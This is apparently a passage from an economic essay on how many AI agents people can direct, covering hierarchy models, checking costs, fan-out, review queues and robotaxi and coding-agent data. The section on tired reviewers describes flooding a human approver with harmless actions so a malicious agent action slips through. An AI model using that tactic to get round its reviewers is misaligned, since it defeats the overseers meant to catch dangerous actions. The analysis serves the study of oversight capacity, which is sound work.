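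One way to reduce delay is to have fewer layers. Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (2009) gives the example of General Electric, which split its financial business into four businesses in 2002 so that their leaders would report directly to the chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, who wanted faster decisions. Patacconi shows that urgency can favor wide spans and few layers if workers gain a lot from specializing, whereas early models of delay imply that it favors more layers, because these allow more people to work in parallel.

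Chen and Suen (2015), in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, add delay to Garicano's model by making a solution worth less the higher a problem has to go. In their model, firms respond by teaching workers more and having fewer layers and wider spans. They test this with data on Colombian manufacturing plants from 1981 to 1991, assuming that delays cost exporters more than non-exporters. After allowing for size and productivity, exporting is associated with only 0.02 fewer layers, compared with an average of 2.5.

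The effect is about eight and a half times as large when Chen and Suen use the share of other firms in the same region and industry that export to separate cause from effect. By this method, exporting also adds about five people to a manager's span, almost doubling the average of 5.7. Effects this large are hard to believe, especially since the same method shows an even larger effect for importing, which should matter little in their theory. The evidence that costly delays flatten firms is therefore suggestive at best.

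### Measurements of control loss

Few studies have tried to measure how much of a leader's intention gets through. Bartlett's chains don't show how much is lost in firms, because people there can write instructions down, ask questions and hear from colleagues outside their chain of command. Written instructions don't remove the problem, since people misinterpret formal documents too, as the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe has pointed out. Any value of r for firms, including 0.9, is still a guess.

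Ouchi's *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978), which uses 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, comes closest to measuring what is lost between layers. Ouchi distinguishes output control (judging people by their results) from behavior control (supervising how they work). Output control passes through three levels with relatively little loss, but behavior control shows almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions.

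If this carries over to AI, goals and audits of results should survive several layers of management better than instructions on how to do the work. But Ouchi measured whether different levels use the same kind of control. Two managers can both judge people by results and still want different results, so the study does not provide a value for r.

### Cheap tools, wasted work and harmful work

Williamson's limit depends on wages, because a firm stops growing when badly directed workers cost more than they produce. If the workers are AI tools that cost very little, a firm can keep growing even when it directs them much less accurately.

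In a simplified model, each layer passes on the leader's direction correctly with probability r. A tool at the bottom of L layers then does what the leader wanted r^L of the time, and the rest of its work is wasted but harmless. The tool is worth running as long as r^L is greater than its cost divided by the value of well-directed work. With r = 0.9, a tool that costs half as much as its well-directed work is worth can be six layers down. If it costs a hundredth as much, it can be 43 layers down, although only about 1% of its work would be what the leader wanted.

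No firm would need that many layers, since 11 layers with a span of 8 reach 8.6 billion people or tools. Cheap tools therefore relax Williamson's limit so much that it hardly matters, provided that misdirected work does no harm.

The cost cannot fall to zero because directing the tools takes human time. With a span of 8 and ten tools per front-line person, the firm has 8.75 tools per person. If each person costs $70 an hour, direction alone costs $8 per tool-hour. If an hour of well-directed work by a tool is worth $70, the ratio of cost to value cannot fall below about 0.11 even if the AI is free. That limits the firm to 20 layers, which is still more than enough.

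The result is very different if misdirected work does harm. An agent that writes a report nobody wanted has wasted some money, but one that deletes the wrong records or sends patients the wrong dosage can do far more damage than its work was worth. Let m be the harm from misdirected work and k the cost of the tool, both as multiples of the value of well-directed work. The tool is worth running only if

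r^L − m(1 − r^L) > k, or r^L > (m + k)/(1 + m).

The table shows how many layers this allows with r = 0.9.

| Harm from misdirected work (m) | Tool costs half the value of good work | A tenth | A hundredth | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 21 | 43 | No limit |
| A tenth of the value of good work | 5 | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| Equal to the value of good work | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten times the value of good work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

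If misdirected work does as much harm as good work does good, even free tools are worth using at most six layers down. The limit is the same for tools that cost half the value of their work when misdirected work is merely wasted. If the harm is ten times as large, the leader should not use the tools at all, even directly, because the one task in ten they misunderstand does more harm than the other nine do good. Cheaper tools would not change this, but more accurate direction, with r = 0.99, would raise the limit in the last row from zero layers to nine.

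The Navier–Stokes run falls in the top row because the agents that tried to prove the wrong answer used up tokens but did no other damage.

A firm can move its work up the table by checking it before it takes effect. If misdirected work would do harm equal to the value of good work, a check that catches nine in ten misdirected pieces cuts the harm to a tenth of that value. For a tool that costs a hundredth of the value of good work, this raises the limit from 6 layers to 21, not counting the cost of the checks.

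That cost could be large. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that AI agents will make it much cheaper to connect different parts of a business, so the remaining cost of coordination will depend mainly on how many tasks someone has to verify. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this field, expect many small specialized agents to replace large firms in some industries. They say this will happen only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of agents working on it, which requires checks that firms can reuse across tasks.

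A check also has to reflect what the leader wanted. If the person checking received the instruction through the same layers as the tool, both may misunderstand the task in the same way, and misdirected work will pass. Mathematics avoids this problem because a precisely written theorem can go through any number of layers unchanged. For most other work, leaders would have to write the checks themselves or inspect a sample of the results directly, and either would take more of their time.

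## Human experts directing AI agents that know less, or more

An AI agent takes up more or less of a person's time depending partly on what the agent knows. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's hierarchy and work out who would direct whom and who would gain. Their formal model is the closest to a human-directed AI economy, although it does not quite describe one.

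### Five kinds of firm

Problems and requests for help work as in Garicano's model, but each person's knowledge (the share of problems they can solve) is fixed. A firm has at most two layers, with one expert who helps the workers.

AI turns computing power into agents, and an agent can do anything that a person with the same knowledge can do. All agents have the same knowledge, z, because every firm can rent the best system and run as many copies as it likes. This allows five kinds of firm:

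- a person working alone
- an AI agent working alone
- a human expert helping human workers
- a human expert helping AI agents
- an AI agent helping human workers

No firm uses AI agents to help other AI agents, because they would all get stuck on the same problems.

An expert can support n = 1/(h(1 − z)) agents, just as with human workers. If each request takes 24 minutes of an eight-hour day (h = 0.05), the expert can support 100 agents at z = 0.8, 200 at z = 0.9 and 2,000 at z = 0.99.

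These numbers measure amounts of work, since each agent in the model handles one problem a day. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Faster agents get stuck more often, so at z = 0.9 an expert could support only four agents that work 50 times as fast as a person, though those four would do as much work as 200 agents working at human speed.

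Computing power is abundant relative to human time, so people can't help every agent, and some have to work alone. There is always more work to do. An agent working alone produces z units a day on average, and competition between firms pushes the price of renting any agent up to that amount.

### Who gains from AI that can work alone

People who know exactly as much as the AI lose, because an agent can do the same job and their pay falls to the price of an agent. The people who gain are always at the top or bottom of the range of knowledge.

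If the agents know about as much as front-line workers did before AI, the best experts switch from directing human teams to directing agents. The remaining human workers then get help from less knowledgeable people, some of whom used to be workers. This tends to hurt the least knowledgeable, although they can still gain if the agents know enough.

If the agents know as much as experts did, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can get good help cheaply. Some weaker experts go back to front-line work.

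The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, since each of them can direct many agents. This holds only if help is quick enough that nobody would have chosen to work alone before AI, and if some problems remain too hard for the AI. If AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would lose.

### Who gains from AI that can only advise

Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI with AI that can answer questions but cannot do front-line work. In the second case, some computing power sits idle, so renting it costs nothing. People who get help from AI keep everything they produce, and the least knowledgeable gain the most. The best experts do worse than with autonomous AI, because they have no agents to direct and must compete with AI to give advice.

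The article illustrates this with an economy in which each request takes half a day and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving its equations for the least and most knowledgeable people gives the following daily pay, in units of output.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI with z = 0.425 that can work alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
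| AI with z = 0.425 that can only advise | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI with z = 0.85 that can work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI with z = 0.85 that can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |

In this example, AI that can work alone helps the least knowledgeable person only if z is above about 0.71. AI that can only advise helps that person at both levels of knowledge in the table, and the more capable version reduces the ratio of top to bottom pay from more than 4 to about 1.5.

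Total output is lower when AI may only advise. Every firm that can exist under this restriction can also exist without it, and the computing power that the restriction leaves idle could instead run agents that each produce z units a day. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off between output and equality in regulating AI's autonomy.

They use the same distinction to reconcile conflicting evidence. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least skilled customer support staff most. Berger and colleagues found that advertisements for office jobs requiring little knowledge fell after the release of ChatGPT, while those for executives rose. They suggest that the results differ because the assistant only gave advice, whereas employers may have expected ChatGPT to do junior employees' work. That is plausible, but a model that can produce either pattern needs a stricter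 test, such as comparing similar firms whose AI differs only in autonomy.

### How a restriction to tools would differ

Letting AI only advise is much stricter than Aguirre's proposal to restrict AI to tools. It rules out agents working under a human expert as well as agents working alone, while Aguirre's proposal would rule out only agents working alone. A tool could still write a program or draft a contract, as long as a person directed it.

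If AI could be used only as a tool, output would therefore lie between the model's two cases. It would be at least as high as with AI that only advises, because firms could still use AI that way, and no higher than with no restriction.

The model also leaves out most of the reasons for having such a rule. Like Garicano's, it assumes that subordinates obey, mistakes are noticed, and agents do no harm when they fail. It can therefore help estimate the economic cost of a restriction, but not how much harm the restriction would prevent.

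### What an expert's attention is worth

Without any restriction, n agents working alone would produce nz units a day. With help from an expert who can solve a share q of all problems, they produce nq. The expert adds n(q − z), and Ide and Talamàs show that the expert earns the same amount.

This amount falls as the agents improve, even though the expert can support more of them. With h = 0.05, an expert can answer 20 requests a day no matter how much the agents know. Better agents pass up only harder problems, and the expert can solve a smaller share of those. An expert with q = 0.95 can solve three quarters of what agents with z = 0.8 pass up, half of what agents with z = 0.9 pass up, and none of what agents with z = 0.95 pass up. Only an expert who could solve every problem would keep adding 20 units a day as the agents improved.

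Now suppose a law bans agents from working without a human supervisor. Ide and Talamàs do not study this rule, so what follows extends their model. If there is more computing power than people can supervise, the surplus sits idle and renting an agent costs nothing. An agent without a supervisor produces nothing, so the expert's attention is worth the team's entire output, nq. The table compares the two cases for an expert with q = 0.95 and h = 0.05.

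| Agents' knowledge (z) | Agents per expert | Value of the expert's day if other agents may work alone | Value of the expert's day under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 15 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0 | 380 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,980 |

In the last row, the agents know more than the expert, so they produce 0.99 units each with or without help. The ban keeps human attention valuable even though human knowledge adds nothing to output. Someone who knew nothing about the work would be worth as much as the expert, because any person satisfies the law.

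This would make pay much more equal. With z = 0.8, a supervisor who knew nothing would be worth 80 units a day, compared with 95 for the expert. All the income would go to supervisors and none to the owners of computing power.

The ban could greatly reduce output. Suppose there are 1,000 agents for every expert. With z = 0.8, each expert can supervise only 100 of them, and the ban cuts output by 88%. The loss is 79% at z = 0.9 and 60% at z = 0.95. At z = 0.99 there is no loss, because each expert could supervise 2,000 agents, more than the 1,000 available. Expert attention is then no longer scarce and loses its value, so the value in the last row of the table would hold only if there were more agents.

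The economic loss from such a ban is therefore largest when computing power is plentiful and agents still need help fairly often. The loss shrinks over time if agents improve faster than their numbers grow. These conclusions assume that supervisors only answer requests, and would not hold if supervisors also had to check everything.

Firms would have a strong incentive to break the rule, and it would grow as agents improve. With z = 0.9, a supervised agent produces 0.95 units a day, but firms compete for supervisors, so the supervisor receives all of it. If the agent is unsupervised, it produces 0.9 units a day and the firm keeps all of them.

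A firm could also legally get around a ban on unsupervised agents. Once agents know as much as their supervisor, asking for help achieves nothing, so the firm could tell them to stop asking and name one person as the supervisor of a million agents. The ban would limit the number of agents only if the law specified how much attention counts as supervision.

The case for the ban is stronger if failures do harm. Suppose an unsupervised agent causes damage worth m units when it fails. Its average value is then z − m(1 − z), which for z = 0.9 is zero when m is 9 and negative when m is larger. If firms had to pay for the damage, they would leave agents with negative average value idle even without a ban, which is one argument for the strict liability that Aguirre also proposes. A ban makes the most difference when other people bear the damage or when no firm could afford to pay for it.

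### If work runs out

All of this assumes there is always more work to do. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) considers the case where there is more computing power than useful work. Renting an agent then costs nothing, even without a ban. If AI can work alone, people who know less than it does lose their jobs, and if it knows more than nearly everyone, it does most of the work. Garicano calls this outcome "Full dystopia (or utopia?)". If AI can only advise, people still have to do the work, and pay becomes more equal as the AI improves. The choice between the two kinds of AI therefore matters most when computing power is cheapest.

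A shortage of useful work would also limit how much a ban on unsupervised agents could raise people's pay. At z = 0.99 and h = 0.05, each person can direct as much work as 2,000 people do. Unless there were that much useful work for every available supervisor, some supervisors would have nothing to do and their attention would lose its value.

### When somebody has to check the work

Real AI systems also make mistakes without detecting them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Garicano's model in which AI produces wrong answers that look right, so firms have people check everything the AI does. A span in this model is the number of human workers per human expert, so it is not a tool span.

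In the version most like directing tools, AI does the easiest share r of the problems. Human workers do the rest, check all of the AI's work and redo whatever is wrong. Let v be the time it takes to check a problem and d the time it takes to redo one, both as a share of the time it would take to do it by hand, and let e be the AI's error rate. The human work per problem then falls from 1 to

1 − r + r(v + e × d).

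At first AI takes over only easy problems that workers rarely asked experts about, so the firm needs fewer workers but nearly as many experts, and spans (the number of workers per expert) narrow. The firm also hires workers who know more, partly because they must be able to check the AI. As AI takes over harder problems, these workers need to know still more, and they ask for help less often, so the firm needs far fewer experts and spans widen.

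One of the paper's illustrations assumes that checking takes 40% as long as doing the work and redoing it takes 80% as long. With those times and an error rate of 10%, the span is 3.4 without AI. It falls slightly, to about 3.3, when AI does 40% of the problems, then rises to 5.8 at 80% and 10.6 at 90%.

The paper's formula also implies that spans narrow at first only if workers would solve fewer than half of their problems without AI. If they would solve more than half, spans widen from the start.

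AI can also help workers with problems they could not solve alone, while experts check the results. Firms then hire less knowledgeable workers, who need help with more problems. Experts can then spend more time in total, even though they spend less on each problem. The condition is reversed here, so spans narrow at first only if workers would solve more than half of their problems without AI. The same condition applies when AI speeds up the experts' answers.

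Spans fall most sharply when AI takes over answering workers' questions and experts check the results. With the costs from another of the paper's illustrations and the same 10% error rate, the span drops from 3.6 to 2.1 as soon as the firm adopts the AI. It does not return to 3.6 until the AI can solve about 96% of all problems. The initial drop happens whether workers previously solved more or less than half of their problems.

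Xu and colleagues describe narrowing followed by widening as a pattern across all the uses of AI they study. For most of those uses, the direction depends on how much workers knew at the start, so a manager would have to measure that knowledge to predict it.

They compare their results with evidence that companies have been hiring fewer junior employees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 13% since 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, with little change in senior employment. Both findings are consistent with narrower spans of control, but neither shows how many workers report to each expert, and firms can have fewer juniors per senior for many other reasons.

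### How checking limits the number of tools

In the model, when AI tools handle nearly all of the problems, each worker can oversee at most 1/(v + e × d) workers' worth of AI output. With the values above, that is about two, no matter how capable the AI becomes. For one person to oversee 100 workers' worth of output, checking and redoing problems would have to take only 1% as long as doing them all by hand.

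Checking would also change the spans in Ide and Talamàs's model. Suppose the expert spends 1% of the day, or about five minutes, checking each agent's work as well as answering its requests. The number of agents per expert becomes

n = 1 / (h(1 − z) + 0.01).

With h = 0.05, the expert can now direct 50 agents at z = 0.8 instead of 100. The number falls from 200 to 67 at z = 0.9, and from 2,000 to 95 at z = 0.99. Even with better agents, it could never exceed 100. Very large tool spans therefore require both agents that rarely need help and work that people can check very quickly or need not check.

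The checker's knowledge is another limit. Workers in Xu and colleagues' model can check only problems they could solve themselves, and in the main version the experts can solve everything. That assumption suits AI that knows less than its supervisors. If an AI system knows more than anyone available to check it, people need another way to recognize a correct answer, such as the Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes run. Xu and colleagues expect their predictions to fit best in fields such as software, law and finance, where people can usually tell whether work is correct and mistakes are expensive.

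### Replacing people one position at a time

AI could also replace the managers. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a hierarchy in which either a person or an AI system can fill any position. Their principle is that a firm should replace a person when AI costs less after adding an allowance for risk:

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk,

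where λ measures how much the firm cares about risk. AI's risk includes unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation.

Suppose a person costs $70 an hour and the allowance for that person's mistakes is $5. The firm should replace the person with an AI system that costs $7 an hour if the allowance for the system's mistakes is below $68. In the basic model, the firm switches completely as soon as AI becomes slightly cheaper, so replacement could be sudden even if AI improves gradually.

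The principle makes sense as accounting, but it treats the cost of each position as independent of who fills the others. In a knowledge hierarchy, replacing workers who solve 90% of problems with agents that solve 80% doubles the number of problems passed up to experts. An expert who could support 200 workers can then support only 100 agents, so the cost of additional experts may cancel the saving on front-line workers.

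Banerjee and Singh also conclude that AI can lead to fewer layers and wider spans, but they assume that when AI makes managing cheaper, the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs. If the number of front-line positions stays the same, the remaining managers must have wider spans. The model does not derive these spans from managers' time, so it provides no evidence that managers could handle them.

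Their result on legal minimums is more useful for a human-directed AI economy. If the law requires people to do a certain share of the work and AI is cheaper than every available person, a firm minimizes its costs by giving people exactly that share. Likewise, once experts no longer add anything to what agents can do alone, a firm that only wants to cut costs will give each agent the least human supervision the law allows, and that minimum will determine how many agents one person directs.

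## How many machines one person can attend to

The number of agents one person can direct depends on how often each agent needs attention and for how long. Robotics researchers have studied this question since at least the early 2000s, because it also arises when one person supervises several robots.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. A robot works usefully by itself for a while (its unattended time) and then needs a person for a while (its attention time). The person can look after the other robots while the first one runs, so

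fan-out = 1 + unattended time / attention time.

If each AI agent runs for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can manage a fan-out of 1 + 60/5, or 13 agents. Each agent's cycle lasts 65 minutes, which is exactly enough time to give 13 agents five minutes each. Those five minutes have to cover everything the person does for an agent, including noticing that it has stopped and remembering what it was doing.

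Fan-out is the tool span, T, calculated from time. Each agent here uses a thirteenth of the person's time, so the rule that a manager's largest span is 1/*c* also gives a fan-out of 13.

Either doubling the unattended time or halving the attention time would raise the fan-out from 13 to 25. Unattended time has been growing. Anthropic (2025) found in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that its coding tool, Claude Code, went from about 10 actions before needing human input to about 20 within six months. If actions and interruptions took as long as before, this change alone would nearly double the fan-out. Even so, more than half of the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

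### Waiting for a person

The formula assumes that agents take turns perfectly. In practice two agents may stop in the same minute, and then none for the next quarter of an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. If the person is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before they get to a request is

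wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average time per request.

When a person is busy 80% of the time, requests wait four times as long as it takes to handle one. At 95%, they wait 19 times as long. If each request takes five minutes, the waits are 20 and 95 minutes. The fan-out of 13 would keep the person busy 100% of the time, and the wait would grow without limit.

Some requests can't wait that long. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, ties the time allowed for a human response to how long an action stays reversible. In the simple queue, about 11% of requests wait more than 50 minutes when the person is busy 80% of the time, and 58% do when the person is busy 95% of the time. Anyone who has to meet deadlines therefore needs a fair amount of idle time.

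This model is too pessimistic for a small fleet, because an agent that is already waiting doesn't make further requests. The classic problem of one mechanic who repairs a fixed number of machines fits better. The table applies it to agents that, on average, run for 60 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Agents running on average | Average wait before the person responds |
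|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 4.5 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 70% | 8.4 | 7 minutes |
| 13 | 85% | 10.1 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 99% | 11.9 | 36 minutes |

With 13 agents, about ten are running at any moment and the other three are waiting or getting help. Going from 13 agents to 20 adds fewer than two running agents and triples the wait. The person can't keep more than 12 agents running, however many there are, because they can answer only 12 requests an hour.

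Firms may still choose long queues. A waiting agent produces no tokens and costs very little, whereas a waiting person costs $70 an hour in the earlier examples. If delay does no harm, a few idle agents are cheaper than an idle person.

### A limit that longer runs do not remove

Under the fan-out formula, one person could direct any number of agents if the agents ran for long enough and the attention each one needed stayed the same. If each agent needed five minutes of attention after a 40-hour run, the fan-out would be 481. But an agent that has worked for 40 hours has usually produced more to review than one that has worked for an hour.

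Suppose that reviewing takes a fraction φ of the time the agent ran, on top of a fixed time *a* for each interruption. After an unattended time U, the agent needs a + φU of attention, so

fan-out = 1 + U / (a + φU).

As U grows, the fixed time *a* matters less, and the fan-out approaches 1 + 1/φ. It can never exceed this, however long the agent runs alone. The table shows the fan-out when each interruption takes five minutes plus the review.

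| Review time as a fraction of running time (φ) | 1-hour runs | 8-hour runs | 40-hour runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 97 | 481 | None |
| 5% | 8.5 | 17.6 | 20.2 | 21 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 11 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If nobody reviews the work, making each run 40 times as long multiplies the fan-out by 37. With a review fraction of 10%, it multiplies the fan-out by only 1.7, and nearly all of that gain is reached once runs last eight hours.

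Faster agents have a higher review fraction, because they produce more work to review in the same time. Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person, and reviewing its work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand. In an hour, the agent does work that would take a person ten hours, and reviewing that work takes an hour. The review fraction is therefore 100%, and one person can direct at most two agents. As in Xu and colleagues' model, checking limits the amount of work one person can oversee.

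How review time grows with the amount of work therefore matters much more than how long agents can run. Review time hardly grows when a computer checks a proof, for example, but it may grow faster than the work when the task is a change to a program, since one large change is often harder to follow than several small ones. Reviewing only a sample of the work also lowers φ, but lets some mistakes through. The attention floor, the time that no amount of AI assistance can remove, depends on how much AI can help with the review itself.

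### When agents should ask

Agents can also save people time by finding answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on one person to answer their questions. Each agent's task is missing one detail, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, and old records may contain it. In each period an agent can either search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the detail. It can also ask the person a question and carry on, then withdraw the question if a search finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

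Each period that a task remains unfinished adds a penalty, which is higher for urgent tasks. Searches, interruptions and answers add penalties too. The aim is to minimize the expected total.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and a search finds an answer that is there half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. How long the agent should keep searching depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person. In an example with these numbers, an agent with no other work should ask at once if an interruption is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay. It should ask after three failed searches if an interruption is eight times as bad, and after six if it is 60 times as bad.

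An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches for one. In another of the paper's examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when an agent is given one extra unit of work. A firm that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would discourage them from asking when they should.

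It is harder to decide whose question the person should answer first. A natural rule would be to score each question by its urgency and the chance that a search will succeed, and then answer the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for one agent at a time is always right. They use an example with a person who is always available and records that take only one search:

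| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. Once C is added, the person should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65. Answering A first would leave B and C, both of which will almost certainly need the person. If the person answers B first, A will probably be resolved without the person's help in the meantime, and the person can go straight on to C. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a score calculated for each task separately cannot give the right order in both cases.

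The paper's method calculates how much the cost of each pair of tasks rises when they share one person instead of having one each, and uses the sum of these increases to choose what every agent does next. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

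Most of this saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, which an agent can do alone. The full method saves just 1.1% compared with having each agent consider only its own task. Coordination matters more in large fleets. In separate simulations, it saves 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also had language models choose suppliers under these rules, with a script that always gave the right answer standing in for the person. When searches were costly, coordination saved nothing if the person was always available and 11% on average if the person was rarely available, although the latter saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. Agents in the model also never act on a wrong guess, so nobody has to review their work, and the savings apply only to time spent answering questions.

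### Tired reviewers

A shorter queue does not help if the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects actions proposed by a coding agent, such as deleting files or publishing a program. The data are 125 actions, most deliberately hard to judge, and Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or too dangerous to allow. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, an AI model scores the rest, and actions that score above a threshold go to the reviewer.

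The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a fixed number of reviews. After that, every further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
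|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending about two thirds of them, because reviewing harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the reviewer tires after 25 reviews and the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

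Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in real people, so the model shows only that too much review could be dangerous. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. In this model, a firm could avoid the problem by hiring more people, since five reviewers who each stayed fresh for 25 actions could check all 125 and catch every dangerous one. The result is best read as a limit on how much one person should review, which is also a limit on tool span.

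Even reviewers who never tire can fall behind. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model human review as a queue and ask which cases an AI system should send to it. The best rule sends fewer cases as the backlog grows and more when the AI becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain point, no rule can maintain safety standards without the backlog growing endlessly. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases an hour, 2% of them need a person, and each person can review six an hour. Four people can then review all 20 cases that need them. If the AI becomes less reliable and 5% of cases need a person, the same four people can review fewer than half of the 50 cases. A firm that hires just enough reviewers for normal conditions will have too few when the AI starts to fail.

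### Missiles, drones and robotaxis

Experiments with military operators suggest that people's performance drops well before they run out of time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Each operator handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and those with 16 performed significantly worse and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to decline when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the earlier example, a person reaches that point with ten agents instead of 13.

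The loss can be much larger. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting times to the fan-out formula for drones, which cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation and not realizing that a drone needed attention, rather than from queues. Even when operators only had to handle exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. These reductions would lower a fan-out of 13 to about four and eight, respectively.

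One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a US military field exercise in which a single commander deployed a swarm of 100 drones and ground robots at an urban training site. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. The exercise shows that such control is possible, but it involved one trained person on short missions, so it is little evidence of what someone could sustain over a normal working week.

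Robotaxis provide evidence from everyday commercial work. Remote assistants manage them by exception, responding when a car signals for help but not driving it. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, which implies a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. The company seems to have left slack in line with queueing theory, which makes sense because a waiting car may be blocking a street.

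Waymo, which runs a much larger service, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or somewhat fewer counting only the cars on the road.

These ratios leave out most of the people involved. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Remote assistants also don't review completed trips, so their review fraction is close to zero. A robotaxi company can accept this because passengers and other drivers notice most serious mistakes immediately. An error in a contract or program may go unnoticed for months, so robotaxi ratios probably overstate how many office agents a person could direct responsibly.

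### Coding agents

The best public data on how many AI agents people run at once come from OpenAI's Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest number of agents each user ran at once during one week in June 2026. Two agents counted as simultaneous if they worked on separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

| Codex users | Never ran two agents at once that week |
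|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | 63.9% |
| People with accounts through an outside organization | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

Most users outside OpenAI who ran several agents never had more than two running at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

OpenAI's staff are very unrepresentative because they know the models well, can use AI without limits, and work for a company that trains and encourages them to use it. Elsewhere, only 17.3% of active users with organizational accounts, and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts, had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as an example of what could happen where little stands in the way of adoption. They all worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

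Weekly peaks also overstate how busy agents are. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, an average of only about 0.3 agents over an eight-hour day. The top 1% had at least 71 hours a day, which is about three agents around the clock or nine during working hours.

Anthropic's figures are higher and more recent. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These figures exclude fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

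The study, which draws on company records and 17 interviews, describes human attention as the bottleneck. Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that agents spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. Some sessions may be open while people sleep or sit in meetings, but one would also expect this much waiting if idle agents cost almost nothing. Employees have started to build tools that sort the competing requests from their agents, a first step toward AI that filters requests before a person sees them.

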